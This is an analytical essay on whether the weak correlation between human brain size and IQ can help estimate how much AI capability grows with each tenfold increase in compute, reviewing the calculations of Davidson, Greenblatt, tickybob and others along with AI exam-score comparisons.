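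One explanation is that loss is a misleading measure of ability. A brain with slightly lower loss might solve many more problems, because the last small improvements come from learning the subtlest patterns. Millidge develops this idea in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), where he proposes that a network learns the common patterns in its data first and the rarer ones later. In his account, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many patterns, but each new one reduces the loss by less. He compares this to a larger telescope, which resolves finer detail in the same patch of sky.

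On this view, scaling laws could badly understate the returns to size. A brain 8% larger might learn 8% more patterns even though its loss hardly changed. But if small differences in size had large effects on ability, brain volume would predict test scores well, and it doesn't. So the argument can explain why a small difference in loss matters so much, but not why two brains of equal size differ in loss.

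A given reduction in loss also does not always bring the same gain in useful ability. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), another of Millidge's posts, points out that a network trained on ordinary web pages may keep getting better at predicting gossip and forum posts while making little progress in mathematics. The number of patterns a network has learned is therefore a poor proxy for intelligence, unless the task needs those patterns.

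Another answer is that human differences are objectively tiny and only look large to us. Test makers choose problems that some people can solve and others can't, so they leave out the enormous number of things almost everyone can do, such as recognizing a face, and the problems no human could solve. This answer fits the fact that the 15-point standard deviation of IQ is a convention. One commenter found it the most reasonable of the four. Millidge thinks it is partly true, but objects that the ability to advance technology is a real difference, not an artifact of a test.

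His third explanation is that people differ because of harmful mutations, which make a brain work worse than its size would allow. A person with none would have an IQ well above any yet observed, and everyone else would fall short of that level by varying amounts. In a later comment, Millidge adds that damaging a complex system is much easier than improving it. The question then is why human ability spreads so far below its peak instead of clustering near it.

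He suspects that such mutations add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would harm long chains of reasoning, where errors accumulate, more than quick tasks such as recognizing an object. It would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since a noisier brain has to gather signals for longer to decide reliably.

The evidence for this is mixed. The low genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence is consistent with such mutations having a large effect on intelligence. But scans of nerve fibers added almost nothing to the prediction of g in UK Biobank, which is weak evidence against the idea that noisy long-distance signals are the main cause. Such scans are too coarse to detect noise at individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Millidge's claim that the mutations can't work by changing brain size is too strong, since genetic variants that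 affect brain volume tend to affect intelligence too.

If mutations are the main cause of differences in intelligence, removing them would bring smaller and smaller gains as people approached the ideal for their brain size. Further gains would then require larger brains. The returns to size could therefore be important once most of the mutations were gone, which nobody can yet observe.

The last of the four is that some people's brains have a better architecture and so get more from the same number of neurons. Millidge doubts this because he would expect large differences in design to show up on brain scans and to come in distinct types. IQ instead follows a smooth bell curve, which is consistent with many small genetic effects added together.

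A commenter replied that brains could differ in their settings rather than their design. Engineers choose a network's learning rate, which controls how far it adjusts its parameters after each error, and a poor choice can spoil the result. Brains may have many comparable settings, such as how the timing of two neurons' signals changes the connection between them, and small genetic differences could shift each one slightly. Millidge agreed that this explained a smooth range of IQs better than architecture did. Another commenter suggested that a brain whose synapses recovered 10% faster might gain about as much as one with 10% more densely packed neurons. If so, two brains with the same volume and neuron count could differ in effective capacity.

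Differences in motivation also came up in the same discussion. A child who thinks about mathematics all day gets far more practice at it than a child who thinks about people, so genes that shape interests also shape what a brain learns from. Millidge replied that researchers can separate general aptitude from interest in a particular subject.

Overall he favors a combination of the mutation account and the idea that a small drop in loss makes many more tasks solvable, with a small contribution from the choice of tests. The two main parts fit together well, since mutations would cause the differences in loss between brains of similar size, and those differences would be conspicuous because they affect so many tasks. But the combination doesn't determine the return to size. A larger brain might also be able to solve many new tasks, or the noise from mutations might outweigh whatever the extra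 tissue could add.

### Whether species give a clearer answer

The commenter who listed the many ways in which brains differ, from insulation to energy supply, also argued that the effect of size is hard to see between two people, because comparing them is like comparing two neural networks trained with randomly altered settings on faulty computer chips. The commenter expected the effect to be much clearer in averages for whole species, which cancel out these individual differences.

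This explains why the human correlation is low, but it is a weaker objection to the human slope, because random differences between people also cancel out in a large sample. Nave and colleagues studied 13,608 people, so the average score at each brain size already smoothed out many individual quirks. Comparing species covers a far wider range of sizes, but species also differ systematically in ways that averaging can't remove, including the algorithms that Yudkowsky credits for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* gives the example of crows and parrots, which are clever despite their tiny brains because their neurons are small and numerous. A comparison by brain size would underrate their intelligence.

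In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern accepts that the correlation between brain size and test scores in humans is partly causal, but finds it surprisingly small even for a measure as crude as volume. Gwern also describes the slope between species as shallow. People can even survive the loss of half the brain if it happens early enough in life. To explain this, Gwern proposes that brains have far more connections than they need to store what they learn, and that the surplus helps them find general rules instead of memorizing details. Gwern rates this explanation as unlikely to be right.

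Surviving such an operation is weak evidence about returns to brain size, though. If the slope of IQ on brain volume among humans held that far, losing half of an average brain would lower IQ by 22 to 30 points, and a patient could still lead a fairly ordinary life.

### Where the two accounts meet

Yudkowsky and Millidge disagree less about hardware than they seem to. Yudkowsky argues that history refutes the rule that every fixed gain in ability requires multiplying the amount of hardware, while Millidge starts from something close to that rule. But Yudkowsky's evidence is the total gain from larger brains and better algorithms together, whereas Millidge's scaling laws describe the gain from size alone, with the design unchanged. Slow returns to size are compatible with the rapid rise of human intelligence if better algorithms produced most of that rise.

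Recent AI models show how the two can coexist. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* notes that very small new models are far more capable than huge ones from a few years ago, mainly because of better training data. Someone who compared these models without accounting for their training might find little relationship between size and ability. Yet developers get better results from a larger network when its data, design and training method are good enough to use the extra capacity. If any of these is lacking, added size may help very little.

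Differences between people could hide a return to size in much the same way. Von Neumann's advantages and Millidge's mutations both cause large differences among brains of similar size, so they can explain why the correlation is low. But they don't measure the effect of enlarging a brain while leaving everything else unchanged.

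## Davidson and Greenblatt on what the correlation implies for AI

Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt use human brain size to make forecasts about AI, while Yudkowsky and Millidge treat it only as a clue about larger minds. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) draws on it to estimate how quickly AI could go from doing some of people's mental work to doing all of it. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used it in June 2025 to estimate how much more capable an AI becomes with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

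### The gap Davidson wanted to measure

Davidson imagines an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by how much people earned from it in 2020. His best guess is that training an AI that could do all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude more. In a summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

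The size of the gap affects how long people have to adapt. Davidson estimates that if human investment alone drove progress, developers would need about eight years to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude and two or three years to cross a gap of two. AI that sped up research would shorten both times.

If a somewhat larger brain makes a person much more capable, a somewhat larger network might go from doing a few jobs to doing nearly all of them. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list a large effect of brain size on intelligence as the first argument for a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude between those two stages. The arguments for a larger gap include the huge variety of tasks in the economy and AI's much greater suitability for some of them than for others.

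### Davidson's calculation

Davidson took most of the reasoning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It has five steps:

1. A brain 10% larger might raise IQ by about 4.5 points. This is close to the 4.4 points implied by a correlation of 0.24 and a spread in brain volume of 8.2%.
2. A brain's computing power is proportional to its volume, and making a network 10% larger helps it as much as making a brain 10% larger helps a person.
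3. Multiplying by 1.1 about 24 times gives a factor of ten. A network ten times larger therefore gains 24 × 4.5, or about 110 IQ points.
4. Training compute rises with the square of network size. A network twice as large needs twice the computation for each piece of data, and developers get the best results by also doubling the data. A network ten times larger therefore takes 100 times the compute.
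5. A gain of 110 points would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson judges that this would be enough to go from doing less than 20% of tasks to doing nearly all of them, so the gap is two orders of magnitude.

Other assumptions make the gap smaller. People with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much computation over a lifetime. If AI training worked the same way, the gap would be one order of magnitude. Starting at an IQ of 70 and ending at 125 would also halve the original gap. With both changes, the gap shrinks to half an order of magnitude, or about a threefold increase in compute.

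Davidson settles on about one order of magnitude for this calculation, then raises his best guess based on human brain size to two or three because AI's strengths are so uneven. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, but someone with an IQ of 45 can't. He gives the brain-size evidence a weight of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. He gives a weight of 4 to differences in how much compute AI needs for different kinds of task, which suggest a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Because that gap is larger, the brain-size evidence lowers his overall estimate.

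The IQ range in the last step is a guess, and no data on brains support it. The calculation also assumes that size causes the whole slope. If size causes half of it, a tenfold larger network gains only 55 points. Gaining 110 points would then take a network 100 times larger and 10,000 times the compute, so the gap would be four orders of magnitude instead of two. Davidson's overall best guess is also four orders of magnitude.

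David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed Davidson's work, argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that an IQ range can only set a minimum for the gap. Tasks that demand a higher IQ from people are not always the hardest for machines, so an AI that can do everything has to master both the tasks that are hard for people and those that are hard for machines. He adds that when several arguments each set a minimum, a forecaster should use the highest one, whereas Davidson seems to average them. This is a good objection, and it makes brain size a weak reason to expect a small gap.

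A summary of Davidson's work on Astral Codex Ten gives a different version of the argument, in which the gap might be very small because the brains of less and more able people differ in size by less than a factor of ten. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of size, because most of the difference in ability has other causes. At a correlation of 0.24, people with IQs of 155 would have brains only about 15% larger than people with IQs of 45. Davidson instead calculates how much extra size would produce the whole difference by itself, and gets about a factor of ten.

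Davidson also compares species. He estimates that human brains have about three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains and perhaps another threefold advantage from better algorithms. If the step from chimpanzee to human crossed the gap, the gap would be one or two orders of magnitude. If a rat's brain could evolve to do 20% of cognitive tasks, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph points out that primates have similar brains, so a primate with a growing brain might overtake people at almost everything at about the same time. An AI with a different design could become useful at many tasks long before it could do them all.

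### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt estimates how many standard deviations of human ability an AI gains from each tenfold increase in training compute. He assumes that one standard deviation of brain size is 12% of average volume and corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. Multiplying by 1.12 about 20 times gives a factor of ten, so he treats a tenfold larger brain as about 20 standard deviations larger. The corresponding gain in IQ is 20 × 0.3, or about 6 standard deviations.

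This version assumes that training compute rises in proportion to brain size. If data grow along with size, ten times the compute can train a network only about 3.2 times larger, and the gain falls to 3 standard deviations. Greenblatt gives an overall range of 2 to 6.

Greenblatt considers several other adjustments. Larger brains might have more synapses per cubic centimeter, in which case a 12% larger brain would have more than 12% extra computing power. If the number of synapses rose with the square of volume, the estimate of 6 would fall to 3. Greenblatt gives 5 for a case halfway between, but the same arithmetic gives about 4. A brain ten times larger also uses ten times as much computation to think, whereas an AI trained with ten times the compute typically needs only about three times as much to run. He therefore thinks 4 or 5 is a fairer figure than 6. Aging and harmful mutations are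 possible confounders and could lower it further.

The assumed spread of 12% is too wide. Miller and Penke found a total spread of 8.2% within each sex and put the genetic part at about 7.8%. If the total were 12%, a genetic part of that size would account for only about 42% of the variance in brain size, but their figures imply about 90%. The error makes Greenblatt's estimate too low, because a tenfold increase covers more standard deviations when each one is smaller. With a spread of 8.2%, his 6 standard deviations of IQ would become about 8.8.

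### A reconstruction with the same assumptions throughout

The table below shows the gain in IQ, in standard deviations, from ten times the training compute. It is a reconstruction that neither Davidson nor Greenblatt published. It uses a 9% spread in brain size, between the 8.2% for one sex and the 9.5% for both sexes together, and assumes that every doubling of size adds the same number of IQ points.

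| Correlation | Network 10 times larger, same data | Network 3.2 times larger, more data | Network 3.2 times larger, half the slope causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.34 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The calculation for the middle figure in the top row starts with the natural logarithm of 3.2, which is about 1.15. Dividing by 0.09 gives 12.8 standard deviations of brain size, and multiplying by 0.24 gives 3.1 standard deviations of IQ, or 46 points. If size causes half of the slope, the gain is 1.5 standard deviations, or 23 points. Half is a reasonable assumption given the sibling studies.

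Greenblatt's estimate and the one in this reconstruction are both about 3 standard deviations when data grow with size. The agreement is partly luck, because Greenblatt uses a wider spread, which lowers his estimate, and a higher correlation, which raises it.

### What AI exam scores suggest

Exam results from AI models suggest smaller gains. Greenblatt compared two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams that humans also take. He converted each model's percentile among human test takers into standard deviations from the human average, then took the difference.

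| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and math (college admission) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate school admission) | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus (advanced high school course) | 1.9 |

GPT-4's average lead is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain per tenfold increase is about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 was already close to the top score on the verbal GRE, which may hide part of its lead on that test.

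The result is similar for three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each did about one standard deviation better than the one before in competitive programming and on a high school mathematics contest. Greenblatt thinks each also had about ten times as much compute as the one before for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. This comparison leaves out the rest of the training.

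AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, seems to show larger gains. During one training run it went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, using a little less than three times the compute. That is nearly 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt gives a range of 2 to 4 but notes that Go programs in general took longer to pass through the human range.

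He adopts about 1.2 standard deviations, with "huge error bars". He gives the record of AI models more weight than the brain comparison because he expects automated AI research to continue much the same trend, at least at first. The brain comparison still raises his figure somewhat, and he expects the returns for far more capable AI to move closer to those in the brain.

The 1.2 figure also leaves out part of the effect of the extra compute. In Greenblatt's model, the same tenfold increase allows three times as many copies of the AI to run, each 1.25 times as fast. The brain estimates assume all the extra compute goes into ability, so they should be somewhat higher than 1.2 even if both methods are right.

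A difference in units makes the disagreement larger. The exam figures are in standard deviations of the scores of people who took each exam, and law school applicants probably vary less in ability than the general population. If their IQs have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 15, a gain of one standard deviation on the LSAT corresponds to only 10 IQ points. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes standard deviations from different groups but doubts that this changes much.

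In the reconstruction, a correlation of 0.24 gives a result close to the exam scores only if data grow with size and half the slope is causal. The match doesn't confirm those assumptions, because many other combinations would fit equally well. For example, the whole slope could be causal for brains while AI networks gain less from size than brains do.

### Newer comparisons with human scores

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026) estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 standard deviations, with a range of 25 to 100 points. The method doesn't use brain size. On a typical benchmark, AI models go from solving 10% of the problems to solving 90% as effective compute increases about tenfold. Among people, the chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The post treats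 these two changes as equal, so people between three standard deviations below average and three above would span about two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

That match is doubtful. A benchmark's designers choose how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, so the rise in a model's score partly reflects that choice. One commenter made a similar objection. A better test would track how people and AI models perform on the same individual questions, which nobody seems to have done properly.

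The post also cites TrackingAI, a project that gives AI models IQ tests, including one kept offline so that its answers are less likely to be in the models' training data. Scores on the offline test rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The post puts growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, so the gain is 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations per tenfold increase, close to Greenblatt's figure.

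Davidson and Greenblatt treat the TrackingAI result as a minimum because some test questions are much easier for AI models than for people, and others are much harder. The models' total score therefore rises slowly, even if their chance of answering each question correctly rises quickly. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference between 15 and 50 points, but it also means an IQ score describes an AI model less well than it describes a person.

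### How much compute spans the human range?

The LessWrong user tickybob (2025) reverses Greenblatt's question in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (originally titled *How wide is human level intelligence*; "OOM" stands for order of magnitude). Tickybob asks how much larger an average person's brain would have to be to match a world-historical genius if neuron count were all that mattered.

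Davidson and Greenblatt assume that brain volume explains 5% of the variance in intelligence, which is a correlation of 0.22. For differences in neuron number to produce all human differences in intelligence, the standard deviation of neuron number would have to be 1 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.5, times its actual value. The highest published figure for cortical neurons is 17% of the average, so the required standard deviation is 76%. The most intelligent of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above average and would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 5.9, times the average number of "effective" neurons. Because training compute rises with the square of network size, this corresponds to about 36 times the compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

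The calculation adds the same number of neurons for each standard deviation of ability. With a spread of 76%, this would give a negative number of effective neurons to anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, or about 9% of people. If each standard deviation instead multiplies the number of neurons by the same factor, the genius has about 135 times as many as the average person, and the answer rises from 1.5 to about 4.3 orders of magnitude of compute.

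The post also combines the spread of neuron numbers with the correlation for brain volume. Using volume for both, with a spread of 9% and the same multiplying rule, gives about 2.3 orders of magnitude. Using neuron number for both, with the correlation of 0.50 that a causal role for neurons would imply, gives about 1.9. A figure near two is therefore more defensible than 1.5, but it still assumes that the whole association is causal, and it would double if only half were.

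Commenters disagreed about whether intelligence follows a bell curve. One suggested that it might depend on several factors multiplied together, so that a serious weakness in any one would ruin the result. Ability would then have a long upper tail, and geniuses would be further from the average than a bell curve implies. tickybob replied that test scores do follow a bell curve, but another commenter pointed out that test publishers rescale the scores to fit one. IQ scores therefore don't show how far apart the average person and the genius are in ability.

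### Treating a brain as a network

These calculations treat brain volume or neuron number as the equivalent of a network's size. Davidson defends this by noting that the numbers of neurons and synapses are roughly proportional to brain volume across primates. Within humans, however, he calculates from Pakkenberg and Gundersen's counts that a 10% larger brain has only about 7.7% more neurons. If neuron number is what matters, 10% more neurons would add 5.8 IQ points instead of 4.5, and ten times as many would add about 140 points. He leaves this adjustment out to keep his estimate conservative.

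Total volume may also include much tissue that has little to do with test scores. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that most neurons handle things like vision and movement. The part of the brain that does abstract reasoning could vary more in size between people than the whole brain does. In that case, some of what the calculations attribute to other causes would be due to differences in the amount of relevant tissue.

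Size also adds little ability without training. A commenter on tickybob's post observed that a language model has the same number of parameters before and after training, while its ability goes from nothing to very high. The slope among people comes from brains that have all had years of experience, so it can only apply to networks trained on enough suitable data.

The amount of data is the weakest point in the conversion to compute. Schneider-Joseph finds surprisingly good evidence that species with more cortical neurons take longer to develop. Cats have about 250 million and reach a certain stage in understanding hidden objects at about two weeks, while humans have about 16 billion and reach the same stage at about eight months. But he knows of no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data. He therefore thinks Davidson should halve the gap, from two orders of magnitude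 to one.

The same point applies to Greenblatt's lower figure of 3 standard deviations. When data grow with size, ten times the compute gives a network 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much data. The estimate counts the benefit of the larger size but not of the extra data. If the human slope describes extra size with the same experience, the true gain should be higher than 3. Greenblatt mentions the uncounted data as a reason why even 6 might be too low.

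That argument depends on whether brains and networks have a similar balance of size and experience. Gwern proposed that brains have far more connections than they need to store what they learn. If so, extra size may help a brain less than it would help a network that is short of parameters, and the human slope would understate the return for AI. The slope would overstate the return if larger networks are harder to train well than larger brains.

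### Extrapolating beyond human brains

If the standard deviation of brain volume is 9%, a brain ten times the average size is 26 standard deviations above average on a log scale, and a brain 3.2 times the average size is 13 standard deviations above. Nearly all of the predicted gain therefore comes from sizes that nobody has observed.

Davidson and Greenblatt both assume that each percentage increase in size adds the same amount of ability. At a correlation of 0.24, this implies that a brain 3.2 times as large would add 46 points. If each cubic centimeter added the same amount instead, the gain would be 86 points. If ability leveled off soon after the largest normal brain sizes, the gain would be much smaller than either figure. The human data can't rule out any of these possibilities.

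According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model originally predicted that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updated versions of the model give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The earlier dates reflect how fast developers cross the gap, not how wide it is, so they don't test his use of brain size. The AI Futures team now estimates the compute needed for highly capable AI by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the human brain.
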